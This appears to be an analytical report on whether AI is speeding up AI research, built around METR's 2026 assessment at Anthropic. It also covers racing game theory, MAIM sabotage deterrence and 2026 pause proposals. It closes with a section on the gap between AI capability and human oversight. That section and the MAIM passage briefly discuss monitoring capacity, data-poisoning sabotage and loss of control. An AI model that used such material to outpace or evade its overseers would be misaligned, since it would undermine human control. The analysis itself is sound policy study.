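AI can become more capable every month without progress getting faster, and whether it looks faster depends partly on the scale. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours form a steepening curve on an ordinary chart but a straight line on a logarithmic one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so "accelerating" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a measure. The objection is right, but it applies less to comparisons of the same measure over two periods. If an index that has risen in a straight line for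 years suddenly rises twice as fast, something has changed, even if no one can say how much ability a point represents.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was generally a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. All three measures depend largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. On the fourth measure, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning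 models.

By April 2026, progress on tasks with checkable results had clearly sped up. The change came with a new training method that people had invented, so it was not yet evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try them itself,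 as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. dprkay reads the chart as showing a recent rise of about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.

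| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it allows for error in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are. Changing those assumptions gives the range from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

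METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The overall judgement of about two rests partly on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though it says this is a guess. On the main estimate, Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace, and AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, AI supplies about 0.3 of the extra 0.4 years. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus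 on AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

AI is mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

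Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence but could not describe it, and it warned that much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capability. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

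Anthropic's commercial interests conflict. A company selling shares benefits from a story of ever faster progress, but Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, which gave it a reason to report an estimate below that. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, readers of the public version could easily have assumed a number much smaller than 1.97.

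### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argues in three steps, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, and growth in compute has not sped up, so software must supply all the extra progress. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three from software, making software progress three times as fast as before. If compute used to contribute only half as much as software, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

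Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute matter equally, which corresponds to a σ of 1, so that with compute fixed

*research effort = √(labour × compute)*

If research effort grows with the square root of labour, doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain it. Cotra estimates that researchers are currently sped up roughly tenfold, as if each had ten working days for every calendar day.

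That is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the staff poll, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ, and the required speed-up of labour would be far larger if compute mattered more than labour. A few months earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a much smaller speed-up, in which AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. It called this very unlikely and said that believing it would radically shorten its forecasts. Either AI's usefulness grew enormously in 2026, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's central figure, or Cotra's steps overstate the speed-up of labour it requires.

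### A single speed-up or a growing one

If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, the company has moved to a faster but still steady pace. In an explosion, the acceleration would sustain itself and the pace would keep rising, to three times the old rate and then four.

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a single change explains the data. The index for the best models from all developers began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI were speeding up research everywhere, the leading models should by now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale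 reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. If reasoning training is responsible, Anthropic's pace should stay near its present level or fall back.

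A larger model could also have caused a jump. Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of Anthropic models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the gain might be temporary if Anthropic trained it with more compute than its usual trend. It adds that tuning to internal benchmarks could have inflated the score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that a jump at Mythos with no lasting change was a defensible reading of the public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading because they continue along the steeper line. Their scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

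But they don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. When dprkay redrew METR's chart in this way, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times with a ten-week delay before the new model affected research. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double the old rate. A feedback loop would make the pace rise during the year, but noise could also make it appear to rise, because there are so few models and their scores have such large errors. dprkay also lists noise as a possible explanation.

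Growth can also appear to accelerate when the mix of companies changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic made up more of it each year.

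### How well models predict text

Most of the measurements so far depend on benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to and which stop being informative once models answer nearly everything. *Pretraining loss* avoids much of this. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss measures how badly it does so on text it has not seen:

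*loss = −average of log p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If it improves to one in three, the loss falls to 1.10. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

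More compute and better methods both lower the loss. If the loss fell faster than growth in compute could explain, that would be a sign of faster research.

Standard scaling laws describe the effect of compute alone:

*L = a × C^(−b)*

where *C* is training compute and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.78, then to 1.59 and then to 1.42, so each step is smaller than the one before. To make the loss fall twice as fast under this law, a developer whose training compute had been growing fivefold a year would have to multiply it by 25 a year instead. If a developer's loss suddenly began to fall that much faster, better methods would be a likelier explanation than more chips.

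A developer's record of its pretraining losses could therefore test nostalgebraist's argument. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it does not lower the pretraining loss. If Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in late 2025 than its compute could explain, reasoning training cannot be the full explanation. METR saw a variety of Anthropic's pretraining metrics, according to Mowshowitz, but its public assessment leaves out key intermediate measures. Even a complete record would not show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements, or how much the improvements added to a model's ability to do research.

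In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* presented a chart of loss from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that no acceleration was under way. The line is very smooth, but the paper predicted the losses from the growth in training compute, using a scaling law published in 2020, instead of measuring them. The line could therefore bend only if the growth in compute changed. If AI had discovered a far better training method in 2024, the chart would have looked the same.

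The paper's other chart does use test results. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100, so gains of 16 points a year couldn't have continued for long. The shrinking gains mostly show that the exam had become too easy. The paper was right that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by November 2025, but neither chart could have shown whether it was beginning.

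### What forecasters expected

METR's estimate surprised some of the people who study the question most closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised, says a doubled pace is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that expected superhuman AI by 2027.

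How wrong the low forecasts were depends on which of METR's figures is right. Greenblatt's was far below the central estimate but close to the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

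## Whether competing developers and governments can slow down

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) uses METR's assessment to contrast Anthropic's calls for an industry-wide slowdown with the acceleration of its own development. A developer can honestly want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone, so this contrast doesn't prove that such appeals are insincere, as critics have claimed they are.

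### Two developers and one prize

In a simple model, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can race or slow down. They split the prize if they make the same choice, but a developer that races alone takes all of it. Each racer adds an independent 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which each side loses *D* and neither gets the prize.

If both sides slow down, each gets 50. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning 100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both sides lose *D*. Its expected payoff is 90 − 0.1*D*, and its rival's is −0.1*D*. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and each side's expected payoff is 40.5 − 0.19*D*.

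| *D* | Slow, if rival slows | Race, if rival slows | Slow, if rival races | Race, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 60 | −30 | −16.5 |
| 420 | 50 | 48 | −42 | −39.3 |
| 500 | 50 | 40 | −50 | −54.5 |

When *D* is 300, racing is better for each developer whatever the rival does. Both therefore race and can expect to lose 16.5 each, although each could have had 50 if both had slowed down. Racing is a strategic equilibrium in this game, which is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When *D* is 500, slowing down is better for each developer whatever the rival does, so they don't need an agreement.

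When *D* is 420, each developer's best choice is to copy its rival, so "both slow" and "both race" are equilibria. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in games like these, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In the example, though, the race is the same in every row, and only the size of the damage determines which game the developers are playing. Nobody knows how large that damage would be.

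Nobody knows whether each racer really adds a 10% risk, either. Suppose *D* is 500 and one developer thinks the added risk is only 5%. By that estimate, racing is the better choice for any *D* below 900, so the developer always races. Its rival, which estimates 10%, always slows down. The more optimistic developer then sets the pace for both, even if neither is reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

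In the game so far, the side that loses the race only misses out on the prize. But a government might see a rival's victory as a disaster in itself. If that adds a loss of just over 5 for the side left behind, slowing down is no longer always better at *D* = 500, and "both race" becomes an equilibrium again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this definition has no term for catastrophe, which amounts to setting *D* at zero, so it can't be used to predict how a government that feared a catastrophe would behave.

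### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or slow down. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

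A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The *enmity*, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, *μ*, is higher. Skipping all precautions gains a team one point in the race, which decides most races if *μ* is 0.5 and few if it is 10.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers *s* slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

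*s = μ / (e × n)*

up to a maximum of 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Suppose that all developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can still win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To remove the runner-up's incentive to overtake, the leader has to cut its own safety to Δ/*e*. A leader who is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

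The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands expects that cutting corners will probably make no difference, but a leader who sees a rival close behind knows that it will make a difference. Leaders who see that they are far ahead take full precautions, but close races are common enough to outweigh this. In the model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, although full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability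 and 42% if everyone knows everything.

This result is about information on capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams can't make agreements, so their model has no promises to check. They add that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Outside the model, developers can use a public ranking of AI systems to see how close their rivals are, whereas an inspector who confirms that a rival has kept its safety commitments provides the reassurance that players in a stag hunt need.

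Armstrong and colleagues also treat the race as a single event. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead models three labs over the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share of research for all three labs, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

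At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. A lab that didn't care about beating its rivals would accept the delay for a reduction of less than 0.01, even though it takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. The desire to win explains nearly all of the difference between those two figures. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

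Gan's formula for arrival dates also implies that a 69-month schedule would require the labs to cut research from half of their computing power to about 0.06% of it, which at first would be close to a complete halt. Their computing power doubles every six months, so its growth would soon make up for a milder cut.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario rather than from data, then fitted the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would choose the assumed speed. The model can show why real labs might race that fast, but not whether they do.

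### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments have reason to fear falling behind because a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI progress accelerates, though it will probably matter little if it doesn't. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when AI takes over all its research, and both follow the growth equation without delays. If *r* is 1.39, the leader's software is 1.7 times as good as its rival's when the rival automates its research too, and 14 times as good a year later. If *r* is 0.9, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4 over the same year.

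In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to stop a rival's project to build a very powerful AI before it succeeds. States have reason to do so because everyone is in danger if the rival loses control of the AI, and everyone else is at the rival's mercy if it keeps control. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

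States would begin with espionage. They could then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that a new model disappoints, and then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Next they would launch missile strikes on data centres, and after that they would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defending against all this would be very hard. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in.

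Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that superpowers are already in a state of MAIM, and that it could be stable. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. They also reject a secret national project to win outright, because satellites would detect it and rivals would attack it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection and spell out how they would escalate.

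A threat deters only if the other side expects to lose by ignoring it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage would set its project back by a few months, a loss of 10. The state will give up only if it thinks its rivals are at least 91% likely to stop it. If the loss would be 100, a 50% chance is enough. Threatening more damage can therefore deter a state even when the attack is less certain, but governments are least willing to carry out attacks on that scale.

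In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz questions whether threats to stop a rival from building superintelligence are credible. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb. He also doubts that any attack short of war would be reliable. Missile strikes on data centres could well start a war, and human saboteurs will probably achieve less as AI systems take over the work and check it for errors.

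Rivals would also have trouble knowing when to act. They can see a data centre from space but not whether its chips are serving customers or doing AI research. Even full access might not be enough, because explosive and fading progress look much alike for the first five months in the growth equation, and METR could not measure Anthropic's speed-up precisely after eleven weeks inside the company. Spies might have one advantage, since they could steal the details that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office chat program Slack would let spies into most AI companies.

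Speed may be the worst problem. In the explosive case without delays, software improves about 36-fold between the tenth month and the fifteenth. That leaves little time for an accusation, a denial and an inspection, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. Deterrence looks more workable with a three-month delay in the loop. Bombing the data centres might not undo the progress, because someone may have copied the trained model.

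MAIM may well discourage an open bid for world dominance. It looks fragile as a lasting arrangement, since a state that hid its project successfully would gain so much. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think fear of sabotage will push states towards inspections, and this part of their argument is more convincing.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

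A developer might call for everyone to slow down because it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain from its rivals slowing down even if it kept going, or because it thinks it is in a stag hunt, where it is willing to slow down if they do. What the developer gives up before its rivals slow down is better evidence of which situation it thinks it is in.

On 4 June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It offered Cold War agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The comparison is optimistic, because inspectors cannot count ideas for better algorithms the way they count missiles. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* listed three things a pause would need,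 none of which existed: a way for developers to confirm that their rivals had stopped, agreed limits on speed, and somebody with the authority to call a pause.

Anthropic did not offer to stop on its own. Its post, quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic had filed to sell shares only days earlier, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out to Chinese readers. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company did not intend to pause, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, while the political economist Andrew Hall found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before.

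On 12 September, Amodei made a more specific appeal. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer with the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access.

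Development continued, and a week later Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined research tasks. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start".

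The accord contains no penalties and no speed limit. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, requiring every racing lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would, on its own, lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

On 30 November Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants a law that would require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lie between the start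 of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

The delay equation of Li and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. If *r* is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles in a little over six months, and this doubling time is proportional to the delay. Adding two weeks to the delay would lengthen the doubling time to 7.3 months, while adding 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 10 and 13 months. Anthropic's voluntary step would therefore barely slow an explosion, but the law that Amodei proposes could slow it considerably.

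Anthropic seems to be acting like a player in a stag hunt who isn't yet confident that the others will cooperate. It has made small sacrifices alone and says it wants larger ones from everyone. But a front-runner in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same small sacrifices to help its reputation, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

Governments have mostly issued declarations. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, then asked countries to agree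 on a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Either ban would apply to American developers but not to Chinese ones.

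Chinese officials have become more outspoken about the danger. In November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement binds China, but if its leaders believe the warning, their estimate of *D* is higher than many Americans assume, and the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

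### What would change the equilibrium

At *D* = 420, verification might be enough by itself. Each developer prefers to slow down if its rival does, so inspectors only have to make each one more than 57% confident that the other has slowed down. At *D* = 300, verification wouldn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival has slowed down still gets 60 for racing and only 50 for slowing. To slow down, it would need a binding rule with a penalty.

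The fine doesn't have to be enormous if inspectors catch most violations, but even a large fine can fail to deter if they catch few. If inspectors catch every violation, a fine of 14 makes slowing down the better choice at *D* = 300, whatever the rival does. If they catch only half, the fine has to be at least 27. If they catch one in ten, it has to be 135, which is more than the prize.

The most developed proposal for verification is to place evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Evaluators can see training plans and experiments, which satellites can't detect. But their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Evaluators who reported to a regulator instead of the public could avoid that problem.

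Verification between countries is harder, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and nobody has shown that this would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing worsens the problem by encouraging secrecy and making it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

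In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, another obstacle is that developers can observe a rival's progress only after a lag, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If the lag is six months, a developer that breaks an agreement gets a six-month head start. Inspectors who look only at finished products would therefore catch violations too late.

Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and require government support. A law would make private agreements between competitors unnecessary. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

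Anthropic also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Ending these sales could give American developers enough of a lead to slow down without China overtaking them. It could also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States intends to win rather than slow down, which would make the agreement in the final step of Amodei's plan harder to reach.

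Gan finds that if every lab published all its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Publishing capabilities, by contrast, only shows developers how close the race is. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and the findings would also reach people who want to misuse them.

### The case against slowing down

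Delaying AI could also let people die whom it would have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. The delay would still be worth it, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That trade is easy to accept for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but someone who puts it at one in ten thousand should refuse it. Gan's joint optimum of 69 months leaves out the benefits to customers, so the best pace for everyone might be faster.

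Governments and companies could abuse the power to slow AI down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, least of all led by the company that is winning. A regulator would be more accountable, but if it could block any model, it could also protect favoured companies or reserve the best systems for the state.

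This objection is a particular problem for the racing models. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams because fewer competitors usually means less danger, and in Gan's model, too, each lab races harder when there are more labs. A single developer would have nobody to race, but there would also be no competitor to expose its mistakes or limit its power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could set up a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. A speed limit that also applied to the government's own projects would carry less of this risk than a merger or a licence for a few chosen companies.

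Developers who ignore a slowdown gain on those who follow it. The best freely downloadable models are mostly Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. If the gap were six months, and the leaders halved their pace while the others kept theirs, the others would catch up in a year. It would probably take somewhat longer, because many of them learn from the leaders' output and would have less to copy. The leaders could still use that year for safety work, but a much longer slowdown would have to include the developers who are now behind.

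## Whether human oversight keeps pace with AI capability

Slowing down only helps if developers use the extra time to get better at controlling their models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the problem as a *capability–control gap*:

*gap = capability − control*

Capability here means the things AI systems can do that have serious consequences. Control means the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if neither is accelerating.

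Measuring the gap between AI capability and human oversight by subtraction makes sense only if both have the same unit. Suppose a company's AI agents propose 1,000 risky actions a day, such as deleting a database, and the company can properly check 3,000. Suppose also that proposals double every year, while checking capacity grows by 20%.

| Year | Risky actions proposed per day | Actions the company can check | Gap |
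|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,600 | −1,600 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,320 | −320 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5,184 | +2,816 |

The gap widens every year, but the checks remain adequate for a little over two years, so a widening gap is a warning rather than proof that the safety margin has gone. A narrowing gap can still be unsafe. If a company faces 10,000 proposals a day and raises the number it can check from 3,000 to 4,000, the gap narrows, but 6,000 risky actions a day still go unchecked.

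No single unit measures the gap between human oversight and AI capability as a whole, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't claim to have measured it. The paper warns that a single score could hide the failure of one vital safeguard if others improved. Counting human checks can also mislead, because a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to refuse and a way to change what happens. If ten people share 3,000 approvals in an eight-hour day, they have 96 seconds for each one on average.

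### A fixed share of effort for oversight

One remedy is to reserve part of AI research for oversight. Li and colleagues model this by assigning a fixed share of the automated workforce to oversight and the rest to capability. Each kind of research has its own λ (how much extra researchers help) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find).

In the long run, the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero if λ − β is smaller for oversight than for capability, and grows without limit if it is larger. The share determines the final ratio only if the two differences are equal.

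But the long run can be far off. The table below shows solutions to their equations with the ratio starting at 1, λ set to 1.40 for both kinds of research, and β set to 1.01 for capability.

| β for oversight | Share for oversight | Ratio when capability is 10 times higher | 1,000 times higher | 1,000,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (ideas run out faster) | 10% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
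| 1.5 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 (ideas run out more slowly) | 10% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.4 | 4.6 | 28 |

With 10% of researchers working on oversight, the ratio of oversight to capability falls to about a seventh of its starting value by the time capability has risen tenfold, whether or not oversight eventually outpaces capability. Even in the favourable case, the ratio doesn't recover fully until capability has risen several million-fold. In the version of the model without delays, moving half of the researchers to oversight also means that capability reaches infinity after about 44 months instead of about 17. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that fixed spending on safety is useless.

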